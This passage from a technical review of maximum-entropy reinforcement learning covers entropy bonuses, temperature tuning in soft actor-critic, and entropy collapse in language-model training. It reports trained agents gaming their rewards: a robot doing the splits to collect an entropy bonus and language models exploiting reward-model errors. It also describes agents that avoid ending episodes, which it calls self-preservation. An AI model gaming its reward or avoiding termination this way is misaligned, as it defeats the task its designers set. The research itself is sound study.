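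The modeler therefore chooses which consequences of the inference framing to keep. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) make much the same point about planning in general in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*. A designer has to choose a model of the world, decide which variables the agent controls, and pick the entropy corrections that determine the objective. Calling the result inference doesn't settle any of these choices, so each needs its own reason, such as better performance or fewer disasters.

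Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared kinds of inference on 5,000 small random planning problems. An approximate version of their planning method came closest to the best choices when outcomes were highly random, but some older kinds of inference did better when outcomes were nearly deterministic. This shows that the kind of inference matters more in random environments. It is little evidence about risk-seeking, because the problems had an all-or-nothing reward at the end, and an agent with any of these attitudes to risk would try to maximize its chance of getting it.

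Ito and Kashima prove that in a deterministic environment, every order of the Rényi divergence gives the same policy, even though that policy is random. This fits the earlier result that, under the best policy, the reward minus α times the logarithm of the trajectory's probability is the same for every trajectory. The agent's randomness therefore adds no variance to the quantity it optimizes, so a preference for or against risk has no effect.

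Agents trained to balance a simulated pendulum were also tested on pendulums up to 50% longer. They performed about equally well at the original length, but the more risk-averse agents lost less performance at the new lengths. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one task and one selected policy per setting. Reward scale also limits the range of risk settings that an agent can learn with, because the risk setting multiplies the estimated costs inside an exponential. On the pendulum, learning failed when the order differed from 1 by more than 0.03.

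The scale can also change while a controller is improving. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) describes I2C, a controller that raises a multiplier on its costs as the average cost falls, and becomes more risk-seeking as a result. If the multiplier is too small, the controller does little to reduce its costs, and if it is too large, the controller neglects the dynamics and plans trajectories that the system cannot follow.

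## How entropy depends on the way actions are counted and measured

A designer has to list the actions or choose a scale for them before computing a policy's entropy. Two designers can describe the same machine in the same environment differently, and their agents may then behave differently under the same rewards and temperature.

### Listing an action more than once

Suppose action A earns 1 and action B earns 0.8, with α = 1. The softmax picks A 55% of the time. If the software lists B three times under three names, each copy gets B's original weight, and A's share falls to 29%. An agent that maximizes reward alone picks A every time with either list.

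Listing an action n times has the same effect as raising its reward by α log n. At α = 1, listing B three times adds 1.10 to its effective reward, bringing it to 1.90. At α = 0.1 it adds only 0.11, but A's probability still falls from 88% to 71%. Making rewards larger relative to α therefore shrinks the distortion without removing it. At α = 1, the copies also raise the soft value of the choice from 1.60 to 2.24, so the agent would give up reward elsewhere to reach a state where B is listed three times.

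Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a simulated agent in a building with four rooms. The agent started in the bottom right corner and had 100 steps to reach a goal in the top left for a reward of 1. The list of actions contained up, down and left once each, and "right" n times. With 35 copies of "right", an agent that chooses evenly among the listed actions moves right 92% of the time. As n grew, an agent trained with soft actor-critic failed to reach the goal and stayed near its starting point. The copies change the best policy and also make the goal harder to find during training. Either effect could have caused the failure, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

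### Buses and paraphrases

Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) describes a traveler who is indifferent between a car and a blue bus and takes each half the time. If a red bus that differs only in color is added, the softmax gives each vehicle a probability of one third, although a traveler who doesn't care about color would presumably still drive half the time. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) uses a train instead of a car and notes that the train's share falls toward zero as the number of identical buses grows.

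The cause is a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. It requires the ratio between the probabilities of two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. In our example, A is 1.22 times as likely as any single copy of B, whether there is one copy or three. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) restates Luce's theorem that, if every option has a nonzero probability, choices satisfy IIA exactly when they follow a softmax over some set of numbers. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) recounts that Gerard Debreu gave the standard counterexample in his 1960 review of Luce's book.

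*Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) studies agents that maximize expected utility minus a penalty that depends on each option's probability. Within that family, only the entropy form produces softmax choice and therefore IIA.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, uses IIA to justify the entropy bonus. The usual axioms of expected utility apply only to chance events in the environment. For the agent's own choices, Pitis assumes IIA, that the agent picks better actions more often, and that improving an option never makes a choice less valuable. A further assumption extends IIA to values: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action disappeared. With three or more actions, these assumptions lead to the softmax and the entropy bonus but don't determine the temperature.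 Pitis interprets the bonus as an option premium, the value of being able to choose.

This interpretation works poorly when some actions are copies of others. With three copies of B, deleting one lowers the soft value by 0.27, even though the agent can still do everything it could before. Pitis accepts that IIA fails for similar actions and gives the example of a language model choosing among 11 equally good responses, 10 of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax gives the paraphrases together 91% of the probability and the distinct response 9%.

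One remedy is to choose in two stages, first a group of similar actions and then an action within it. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) considers guesses at someone's favorite pet. Adding "feline" to "dog" and "cat" lowers the share of "dog" from a half to a third under a softmax over the three words, but a model that treats the two cat words as one alternative keeps it at a half. Pitis recommends a general version called the nested logit, which has a parameter for how much a group gains from its size. If that parameter is a tenth of the inverse temperature within the group, the ten paraphrases together get 56%. The nested logit still requires someone to decide which actions belong together. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* infers similarity from a model's internal representations of the options, and guarantees exact invariance for copies whose representations are identical.

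### Correcting the count

The number of actions often differs from state to state even without copies. Mohammadpour and colleagues correct for this by dividing the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions there, so that the largest possible bonus is α in every state. They tested the correction on a task where an agent builds molecules from fragments, and the available actions depend on what it has built so far. An agent with an ordinary entropy bonus tended to pass through states with many actions. The corrected agent found molecules with a higher median reward and found many distinct good ones.

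The corrected bonus still depends on how actions are listed. A state with a single action gets no bonus, but listing that action twice raises the bonus to the full α, the same as for a thousand different actions.

Baram and colleagues replace the entropy of the action with the entropy of the next state. In a deterministic environment, this merges all actions that lead to the same state, so the many copies of "right" count as one. In the four-room test, an agent trained this way reached the goal despite the copies.

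In a random environment, the entropy of the next state also includes the environment's own randomness, which Ziebart's causal entropy leaves out. Baram and colleagues split the next state's entropy into two parts and keep only the part that depends on the agent's choice. Averaged over actions, this part is the mutual information between action and next state, which measures how much knowing the next state reduces uncertainty about the action. On simulated robots, the method clearly helped when rewards were rare but made little difference when rewards came at every step.

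### Changing the units

Continuous actions, such as motor commands, can't be counted one by one. Their entropy is the integral −∫ p log p, where p is the probability density, and multiplying the action variable by a positive constant c adds log c to the entropy.

Suppose one designer writes a motor's command as a number from −1 to 1 and another writes it as a number from −0.1 to 0.1. At α = 0.2, choosing uniformly earns a bonus of 0.2 ln 2 ≈ +0.14 per step on the first range, which has width 2, and 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.32 on the second, which has width 0.2. The gap grows with the number of motors, and with 38 the bonuses are +5.3 and −12.2. Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of a robot whose acceleration is in metres per second squared or feet per minute squared, and argue that the choice of units should not affect the best policy. Converting from the first unit to the second multiplies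 the numbers by about 11,800, which adds 9.4 nats to the entropy.

If all episodes have the same length, the conversion doesn't change how the policies rank, because it adds the same constant to every policy's entropy at every step. Adding a constant to every reward has the same effect. The conversion is also harmless when entropy is only a term in the policy update, because the constant doesn't change the direction of the update and isn't included in the value of future states.

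If the agent can end the episode and its entropy counts as reward, the units can determine what the agent does. The table shows two tasks without discounting, in which nothing happens after the episode ends. In one, the robot loses 0.1 per step until it reaches a goal, and in the other it earns 0.1 for each step it stays upright. The last two columns give the reward plus the bonus for an even choice.

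| Range of the command | Bonus per step | Searching for the goal | Staying upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | +0.14 | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.32 | −0.42 | −0.22 |

The first robot, with the wider range, gains by wandering forever and avoiding the goal. The second robot, with the narrower range, does best by falling over at once, because even the most random policy loses 0.22 per step and more precise control loses more. Neither problem would arise if the rewards were ten times as large.

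### Squashing the actions

A change of units stretches the whole range evenly, but many controllers also transform their actions unevenly. They draw a number from a normal distribution, which has no limits, and squash it into the range that the motor accepts. The designer can calculate entropy before or after squashing, and the two values can rank policies differently by randomness. For example, the function tanh squashes a normal distribution centered on zero into the range from −1 to 1. When the standard deviation of that normal distribution rises from 1 to 5, the entropy before squashing rises from 1.42 to 3.03 nats, but the entropy after squashing falls from 0.67 to −3.69 nats because most of the actions now lie close to one of the two limits.

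He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, trained controllers for a simulated walker with 80 muscles and a simulated dog that has to stand up. They used proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm that usually includes entropy as a term in the training loss. The conditions differed only in the entropy term, and each had three training runs.

| Entropy bonus | Walker: commands near a limit | Walker: return | Dog: commands near a limit | Dog: return |
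|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before squashing | 71% | 13,829 | 46% | 471 |
| None | 30% | 16,011 | 24% | 464 |
| After squashing | 19% | 15,539 | 5% | 594 |

The order of the conditions was the same in every run for commands near a limit. The returns are weaker evidence because there were so few runs and the ranking differed in each task. He and colleagues point out that a fixed change of units after the squashing would not have affected training.

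Calculating entropy before squashing amounts to treating the squashing as part of the environment. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both this option and the alternative, in which the squashing is part of the policy and its correction enters both the current entropy and the value of future states. The motor receives the same command either way, but the objective depends on whether the designer counts the squashing as part of the policy or the environment.

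### Measuring against a reference policy

The usual remedy is to replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. The agent then maximizes E[r] − α D(π‖π₀), where D is the KL divergence, and Schulman and colleagues show that the best policy for a single choice is proportional to π₀ exp(r/α). The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) under π. Changing units or squashing the actions multiplies both densities at each action by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. In the motor example, a uniform policy with a uniform reference has zero penalty on both ranges.

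A designer who changes how actions are listed has to convert the reference to match. Suppose the reference gives A and B a probability of one half each. If B acquires three names that share its half, each gets one sixth, and the agent still picks A 55% of the time. If the designer instead makes the reference even over the four names, A's share is 29% again. An even reference over names stops longer lists from earning a bonus, because it subtracts α log n. But the soft value of the choice now falls from 0.90 to 0.85 when B has three names, so the agent would rather avoid that state. An agent's softmax choices therefore don't determine its attitude to longer lists. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) makes this attitude a parameter. In its model, the standard agent always welcomes another item on the menu, while other settings give varying degrees of aversion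 to choice.

For continuous actions, whether a reference is even also depends on how the actions are measured. A reference that is even over a vehicle's speed, from 0 to 2 metres per second, puts half of its probability on speeds below 1 metre per second, while one that is even over kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, puts only a quarter on them. Pitis calls the choice of reference "an additional modeling input" and notes that soft actor-critic uses ordinary length in whatever coordinates its designer has chosen.

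The reference can also disappear into the reward. Expanding the KL divergence gives

E[r] − α D(π‖π₀) = E[r + α log π₀] + αH(π),

so the penalty is equivalent to an ordinary entropy bonus with α log π₀(a) added to each action's reward. Levine uses this fact to assume an even starting distribution over actions without loss of generality. In the example with three names for B, the one-sixth reference lowers the reward of each copy by 1.79 and that of A by 0.69. The difference of 1.10 exactly offsets the advantage of having three names. The same behavior can therefore come from an agent with one reward and an uneven reference, or from an agent with another reward and an even one. Nothing in the mathematics determines how much of the agent's behavior reflects its goal and how much reflects its default.

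### Can the bonus describe a preference about the world?

A term in an agent's goal is hard to read as a preference about the world if it makes the agent's choices change when a programmer gives an action a second name. Changing the unit of an ordinary utility changes its values but leaves every choice the same. With an entropy bonus, changing the units of actions also leaves choices the same if episodes have a fixed length. Choices can change when actions are duplicated or squashed, or when their units change and the agent can end the episode.

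A defender of the bonus could reply that labels are sometimes part of the world. If three buttons on a control panel run the same motor, which button the agent presses is still a fact, and an agent could coherently prefer to be unpredictable about it. The relabeling argument doesn't rule out such a preference, but the defender has to explain why buttons matter and movements of the motor don't. It is hard to see a reason when the "buttons" are entries in a list that someone wrote for convenience. Pitis's axioms don't provide one, since they apply only after the list is fixed.

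The most promising answer is to count actions as different only when their effects differ. The mutual information between action and next state doesn't change when someone duplicates an action or converts its units. It can also handle continuous commands if the environment is noisy, because commands that differ by much less than the noise lead to nearly the same outcomes. Without noise, it can be infinite. It still depends on how the designer describes the state, since duplicate actions become distinct again if the state records which button was pressed. Using it in place of the entropy bonus also changes the goal. In the earlier choice between two rooms, a second action with the same result as the first would earn no bonus, so the agent would prefer the room with a reward of 1.

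The relabeling argument is not an objection to using entropy as a training aid, because a training aid can reasonably depend on how its user sets it up.

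## How training algorithms set the temperature

A designer who trains an agent has to choose α, usually without knowing how large the rewards will be or how much randomness will help the agent learn.

### Setting the reward scale by hand

In *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues left α at 1 and multiplied the rewards by a constant instead. Only the ratio of the reward scale to α matters, so a reward scale of 5 is equivalent to a temperature of 0.2. In their algorithm, some neural networks learn the soft values and another learns the policy, which moves toward a softmax over those values. They tested it on simulated robots learning to move forward, using a reward scale of 5 for four of the robots, 10 for one version of a humanoid and 20 for another.

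"Soft Actor-Critic" (Haarnoja et al., 2018) reports that the reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning. On a four-legged robot called Ant, a scale that was too small left the policy almost uniform, so the agent made little use of the rewards. With a scale that was too large, the agent learned quickly at first, but then its policy became nearly deterministic and it stopped exploring and got stuck with a poor solution. This second failure comes from the training process. A larger reward scale is equivalent to a lower temperature, which brings the optimal policy closer to the one that earns the most reward, but the agent still has to explore enough to find that policy. The best temperature for learning can therefore be higher than the best temperature for acting, and the paper recommends removing the randomness after training.

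The right scale also varies between tasks. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018) found that scales between 1 and 10 worked well on the standard simulated robots, but a simulation of the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, needed a scale roughly a hundred times larger. Finding that scale by trial and error took about ten times as much data as a single training run. Collecting that much data would be hard on a physical robot, which breaks if it falls too often.

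Even a well-chosen α becomes less suitable during training. As the agent improves, its estimated values grow, so the policy becomes less random if α stays fixed. On a simulated cheetah, the policy entropy of an agent with a fixed α fell slowly throughout training.

### Choosing the entropy instead

Later in 2018, the same research group let the algorithm adjust α. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) starts from a different problem, which is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those with at least a chosen amount of entropy, H̄. The method has four steps:

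1. Maximize E[Σ r], on the condition that the average of −log π(a|s) is at least H̄ at every time step.
2. Turn the condition into a price by adding α(−log π(a|s) − H̄) to the reward at each step. Here α is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that the algorithm adjusts until the condition holds.
3. For any given α, find the best policy. The term −αH̄ doesn't depend on the policy, so this is the maximum-entropy policy at temperature α.
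4. Compare the policy's average entropy H with the target and update α ← α − λ(H − H̄), where λ is a small step size.

α falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. In practice, the algorithm alternates between a small step on the policy and a small step on α, adjusting the logarithm of α so that α stays positive. The usual proof of convergence relies on assumptions that don't hold for neural networks, but the procedure worked in the experiments.

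The usual entropy target is −1 nat per action dimension, which is −6 for the cheetah's six motors and −17 for a humanoid with 17. The target can be negative because the entropy of a continuous action can be negative. If commands run from −1 to 1, a uniform distribution has an entropy of 0.69 nats per dimension, and −1 corresponds to a uniform distribution over about 18% of the range. Like the entropy bonus, the target depends on the units of the action. If commands run from −0.1 to 0.1, the maximum entropy is −1.61 nats per dimension, so no policy could reach −1 and α would rise without limit.

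Dropping the term −αH̄ in the third step is harmless only if all episodes have the same length. When the humanoid policy is at its target entropy, the entropy term subtracts about 17α per step, which creates an incentive to end the episode early by falling over. Keeping −αH̄ would cancel this loss on average.

In *Learning to Walk*, agents with the usual target did as well as or better than agents with hand-tuned temperatures. The range of good targets was essentially the same for every task, including the Minitaur. The physical robot learned to walk in about two hours without tuning.

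### Entropy as an objective and as a constraint

Suppose again that one action earns a positive reward and the other earns 0. The table compares an agent whose α is fixed at 1 with an agent whose target entropy is 0.325 nats, the entropy of a 90/10 choice.

| Rewards | Fixed α = 1: chance of the better action | Target of 0.325 nats: resulting α | Target of 0.325 nats: chance of the better action |
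|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0 | 52.5% | 0.0455 | 90% |
| 1 and 0 | 73.1% | 0.455 | 90% |
| 10 and 0 | 99.995% | 4.55 | 90% |

Multiplying every reward by c multiplies every policy's expected return by c but doesn't change its entropy. The same policies therefore meet the entropy target, and the same one among them has the highest expected return. Since that policy depends on rewards only through r/α, α must also grow by a factor of c. The reward scale is therefore an arbitrary unit again, as it is in ordinary decision theory. The designer now makes an arbitrary choice of entropy target, and training determines the temperature, which measures how much reward the agent would lose per unit of entropy if the target were raised slightly.

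An agent with a fixed α acts less randomly as the gap in reward between actions grows, but one with a fixed entropy target stays just as random. If the rewards were a million and zero, the second agent would still pick the worse action 10% of the time.

Kobayashi (2023) argues in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* that soft actor-critic no longer maximizes entropy once it has a target entropy. The target is meant to be only a minimum, but in practice entropy settles close to it. Kobayashi's version adds a learned amount to the target in each state, so that entropy can stay above the minimum. In simulations, this made agents more robust to deliberate interference.

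In the constrained problem, entropy above the minimum has no value, so an agent should give it up whenever that earns more reward. The second soft actor-critic paper describes this as the expected behavior. Kobayashi's objection to it makes sense only if entropy above the minimum is worth having, either for itself or for a benefit such as robustness.

The target applies to the average over the states that the agent visits, so the agent can still have more entropy in some states and less in others. Suppose it visits two states equally often. In state X the two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, and in state Y they give 5 and 0. With an average target of 0.311 nats, α is 1, and the agent has an entropy of 0.58 nats in X but only 0.04 in Y. Compared with always choosing the better action, it loses a total of 0.30 units of reward over the two states. If it had to meet the same target in each state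 separately, it would lose 0.56, because it would more often choose the worse action in Y, which loses 5 units each time.

This also means that rescaling the rewards leaves the policy unchanged only if they are all multiplied by the same factor. If Y's rewards grow tenfold and X's stay the same, the agent becomes almost deterministic in Y and has to make up the lost entropy in X, where its chance of choosing the better action falls from 73% to 69%.

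A target also doesn't remove the incentive to seek out states with more options. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a room with one action, worth 1, and a room with two actions, worth 0.5 each. If the choice inside the room must have an average entropy of 0.35 nats, the agent has to enter the two-action room at least half the time, because the other room offers no entropy. Multiplying the rewards by ten doesn't change this minimum, whereas with α fixed at 1 it would reduce visits to the two-action room from 55% to about 1%.

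### Lowering α to zero

A designer who wants randomness only as an aid to learning can also start with a high α and lower it to zero during training. Multiplying the rewards by ten then makes the policy lose its randomness earlier, which can affect what the agent discovers, but a successful run still ends with a policy that earns the most reward, whatever the reward scale. The designer must still choose how fast to lower α, and lowering it too soon risks making the policy deterministic prematurely, as happened on Ant with a large reward scale.

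### Why language models lose their randomness

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the model is the policy. When developers train models to reason, an automatic check often gives each complete answer a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, generates several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces that answer. The division removes the scale of the rewards. An entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient therefore has a weight, in units of reward, that varies from question to question. This weight is about twice as high when half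 of 16 answers are correct as when only one is.

GRPO has no entropy term of its own, and the model's entropy usually falls steadily during training. Its answers become more alike, and it stops finding new solutions. Researchers call this entropy collapse.

A small example shows one cause of falling entropy. Suppose a model chooses token A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that A and B always lead to a correct answer while C never does. The average reward is 0.9. The expected update to each token's logit, its score before the softmax, is proportional to the token's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This gives +0.06 for A, +0.03 for B and −0.09 for C. A gains on B even though they are equally good, because the model tries A more often. *SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar result for a simplified model, in which entropy falls when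 an update favors tokens that already have high scores.

*UloRL* (2025) attributes the collapse in entropy to tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with near certainty. In its experiments with three models, entropy rose instead of falling when tokens with a probability above 99% were left out. *DLER* (2025) attributes the collapse to clipping, a safeguard that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The tokens that clipping excludes tend to be unlikely ones at points where the model is uncertain, and these tokens often start a new step in the reasoning. Raising the upper limit keeps more of them in training.

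Raising the sampling temperature T doesn't stop entropy from falling during training. T divides the logits when the model generates text, so at T = 2, a model that prefers one token to another by 90% to 10% picks them 75% and 25% of the time. This changes what the model writes without changing what it has learned, whereas α changes what training rewards. Wang and colleagues varied T while generating answers for ordinary GRPO training, and entropy still fell steadily at every setting.

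### A bonus over 152,064 tokens

An entropy bonus is the obvious remedy, but it rewards a language model for spreading probability over its whole vocabulary, and nearly all of those tokens would make no sense at a given point in the text. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a model with a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. On average, fewer than five of them had a probability above one in a million.

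Suppose that one token is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. At α = 0.05, the best policy chooses the useful token 99.97% of the time. At α = 0.1, it does so only 13% of the time, because there are so many useless tokens. Even at the lower temperature, a model writing a long answer with 4,000 such choices would have only a 29% chance of never choosing a useless token, and a single one can spoil the reasoning that follows.

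Hu and colleagues prove that the entropy term puts the most pressure on the probabilities of the least likely tokens, and that the total pressure grows with vocabulary size and answer length. They note that the actual update also depends on how the model's parameters affect those probabilities. In a softmax, the push on a token's logit is proportional to the token's probability, so the logit of any single rare token barely moves at first. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a bonus will turn a model's output into noise. Their experiments are more direct evidence, since a coefficient of 0.05 destabilized training.

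*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, reports that no fixed entropy bonus coefficient worked. Small coefficients failed to stop the collapse, large ones made the output incoherent, and intermediate ones failed because the pressure toward collapse changes during training.

### Steering entropy during training

Many recent methods keep entropy near a chosen target, as the second version of soft actor-critic does. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes one such method, which adjusts the coefficient of the entropy bonus.

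SCOPE-RL leaves out the entropy bonus and adds extra answers to each round of training, fewer than 2% of the total, using only the correct ones. It generates them at a sampling temperature of 1 + H₀ − H, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2, where H₀ is the target entropy and H is the model's current entropy. The temperature is higher when entropy is below the target, so that training reinforces more unusual solutions, and lower when entropy is above it. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics.

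| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.60 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus, coefficient 0.01 | 51.71 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus, coefficient 0.03 | 51.10 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus, coefficient 0.05 | 47.23 |
| SCOPE-RL, target 0.25 | 53.00 |
| SCOPE-RL, target 0.50 | 54.84 |
| SCOPE-RL, target 0.75 | 53.45 |
| SCOPE-RL, target 1.00 | 53.13 |

Every target beat every bonus, and the choice of target mattered less than the choice of coefficient. A middle target did best, but the differences between targets were small enough that chance may explain part of them.

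Both parts of the design seem necessary. Without the temperature adjustment, entropy fell to 0.018 nats and the score fell to 51.31. When the extra answers included incorrect ones, entropy collapsed again. SCOPE-RL also relies on a deliberate bias. It treats the extra answers as if the model had produced them at the normal sampling temperature. When Wang and colleagues corrected for the temperature difference, entropy declined again.

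Each model also made 1,024 attempts at each problem in a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, to test whether it could still find varied solutions. The original Qwen2.5-7B solved 80% of the problems at least once, compared with 73% after GRPO and 87% after SCOPE-RL. Each trained model differed from the original by only two of the 30 problems, but the three models ranked in the same order on the 2025 competition.

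Other methods change the advantages. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of each token's log probability from its advantage, which favors unlikely tokens, and raises or lowers the multiple during training. This is close to an ordinary bonus, but it acts as an entropy cost because it leaves out the entropy of later tokens. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) discards some answers so that entropy follows a curve the designer set in advance.

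Hu and colleagues include a random number from 1 to 10 in half of the training prompts. Their method rewards some entropy when there is no number and penalizes entropy when there is one, so the model learns to associate different numbers with different solutions while staying confident given any one number. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five benchmarks rose from 45.04 with GRPO to 49.05 with this method, but the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's rose only from 41.22 to 41.42.

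These researchers judge entropy by whether it improves test scores, so they treat it as a means of exploration. It may not be a necessary one, since according to the 2026 survey, developers have achieved strong results both with and without an explicit entropy bonus.

### Entropy in place of a reference model

When no automatic check is available, developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The language model can then learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so its reward rises while its answers get worse. This is called overoptimization. The standard safeguard is a KL penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training.

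In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced this penalty with an entropy bonus. They trained three Pythia models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize online posts. The reward included the bonus divided by the length of the summary, because a model could otherwise get a larger bonus just by writing more. Another language model compared the summaries with reference summaries.

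At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where the KL penalty worked well, all three models overoptimized regardless of the size of the entropy bonus. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model trained stably and improved, but it did about equally well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized with all six bonus coefficients, even at half that learning rate, and never improved on its starting point. The largest model trained stably at 10⁻⁷.

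Çağatan and Akgün explain the difference by what happens when the model drifts away from the reference. Suppose an answer's log probability is −50 under the reference model but has risen to −10 under the trained one. Leaving aside the correction for length, the KL penalty subtracts 40 times its coefficient from the reward, which pulls the model back. The entropy bonus adds 10 times its coefficient, regardless of the answer's log probability under the reference model.

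Reversing the bonus's sign, so that the reward penalized entropy, prevented overoptimization in the smallest model at the higher learning rate, which suggests that the bonus had contributed to the problem there. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, small penalties stalled learning and larger ones led to overoptimization again. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may explain the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable. The failure at the higher learning rate is stronger evidence, because it occurred at all three sizes.

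## What trained agents do when entropy counts as reward

In the worked examples, an agent whose values included future entropy gave up reward to reach states where it could act randomly, and sometimes avoided finishing its task. To look for the same behavior in trained agents, researchers have removed entropy from the values of future states and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

*A Max-Min Entropy Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that, because maximum-entropy algorithms include entropy in the reward, policies learn to reach states where they will have high entropy later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls it a common misunderstanding that soft actor-critic is meant to keep the agent random forever, since a clearly better action can outweigh the entropy term. Both descriptions can be right, depending on how large the rewards are compared with α times the entropy.

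### Three versions of soft actor-critic

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, introduced the terms entropy cost and entropy reward and compared three versions of soft actor-critic. All three update the policy in the same way, by maximizing the average of Q(s, a) plus α times the policy's entropy in state s. This is the entropy cost. The versions differ in the target they use to train Q, where s′ is the next state, a′ the next action and H(s′) the policy's entropy in s′:

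| Version | Training target for Q(s, a) |
|---|---|
| SAC, the standard algorithm | r + δ[Q(s′, a′) + αH(s′)] |
| SACLite | r + δQ(s′, a′) |
| SACZero | r + δ[Q(s′, a′) + αH(s′) − m], where m is a moving average of αH |

SACLite drops the entropy reward. SACZero keeps it but shifts it to average zero. Longer episodes then earn no extra entropy reward on average, but the agent is still drawn to states with more entropy than usual. A difference between SAC and SACZero therefore suggests that the average size of the bonus matters, while a difference between SACZero and SACLite suggests that its variation between states matters.

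### A chain that the agent never finishes

Yu and colleagues first trained the three versions on a chain of five nodes. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 reward per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode stops. Its action is a number from −1 to 1. Actions of 0.8 or more move it right and the rest move it left, so an agent that acts uniformly at random moves right 10% of the time.

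As in the earlier motor example, a uniform choice over this range earns a bonus of 0.14 per step at α = 0.2, which turns the loss of 0.05 into a gain of 0.09. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, wandering forever is worth almost 9, compared with 0 for finishing. The experiment cut episodes off after 50 steps, but the incentive remained because the algorithm treats a timeout as an interruption and still counts the value of the steps that would have followed.

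With α fixed at 0.2, SAC hardly ever reached the end, while SACLite and SACZero learned to do so reliably. When the algorithm adjusted α automatically, starting from 0.2, SAC eventually succeeded every time but needed more training. The agent has a reason to wander until αH falls below 0.05, which happens at α ≈ 0.07 for a completely random policy. In the meantime, SAC's estimated values rose far above the rewards the agent could earn.

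Yu and colleagues then changed the task so that the episode continued after the agent reached the right end, and the agent could stay there without losing anything. All three versions now learned equally well and spent close to the maximum possible time at the right end. The entropy bonus did no harm once it continued after the agent reached its goal, but it didn't visibly help the agent explore either.

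Yu and colleagues call the problem reward inflation, because the bonus raises the reward of every step until the episode ends and adds nothing afterward. When entropy is negative, the bonus instead lowers the reward of each step, as with the robot described earlier that does best by falling over.

### A robot that does the splits

The same thing happened in a more natural task. A simulated two-legged robot earns 300 points in total for walking to a distant goal. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the episode ends. Yu and colleagues trained it with α starting at 1 and adjusted automatically.

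Soon after one million training steps, most of SAC's episodes were running to the 1,600-step limit. At two million steps, Yu and colleagues found that the robot sometimes did the splits and stayed on the ground without moving forward. In that position it could collect the entropy bonus without risking a fall. The penalty for falling is also a reason to stay still, but SACLite and SACZero faced the same penalty and quickly abandoned the behavior.

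The entropy rewards had mostly faded by about 1.2 million steps, because α had fallen. The robot was still doing the splits 800,000 steps later, so a temporary bonus can lead to behavior that continues after the bonus has faded. After five million steps, SAC was still well behind SACZero. On a harder course with pits, stairs and other obstacles, SACZero did worse than SACLite, which had no entropy reward.

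Starting α at 0.1 instead of 1 reduced the problem for SAC on the ordinary course, but it made SACLite perform worse on the harder course, where the robot seems to need a lot of early exploration. In SAC, a high α both increases exploration and inflates the rewards. SACLite separates these effects, so a designer can start with a high α without giving the robot a reason to prolong the episode.

Rewards other than entropy can also affect episode length. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studied agents that earn reward for resembling a demonstrator. When this reward was always positive, the agents failed to learn the tasks and every episode ran to the time limit. When it was always negative, agents tended to end episodes early in tasks that could end in several ways, and they succeeded less often.

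Some researchers want this effect. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, built agents that receive no external reward and aim only to maximize the entropy of their future actions and states. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes how such agents avoid states that end the episode, because they can gain no more entropy after it ends. The avoidance that was a failure to do the task for the walking robot counts as self-preservation for these agents.

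### Manipulation, locomotion and safety tasks

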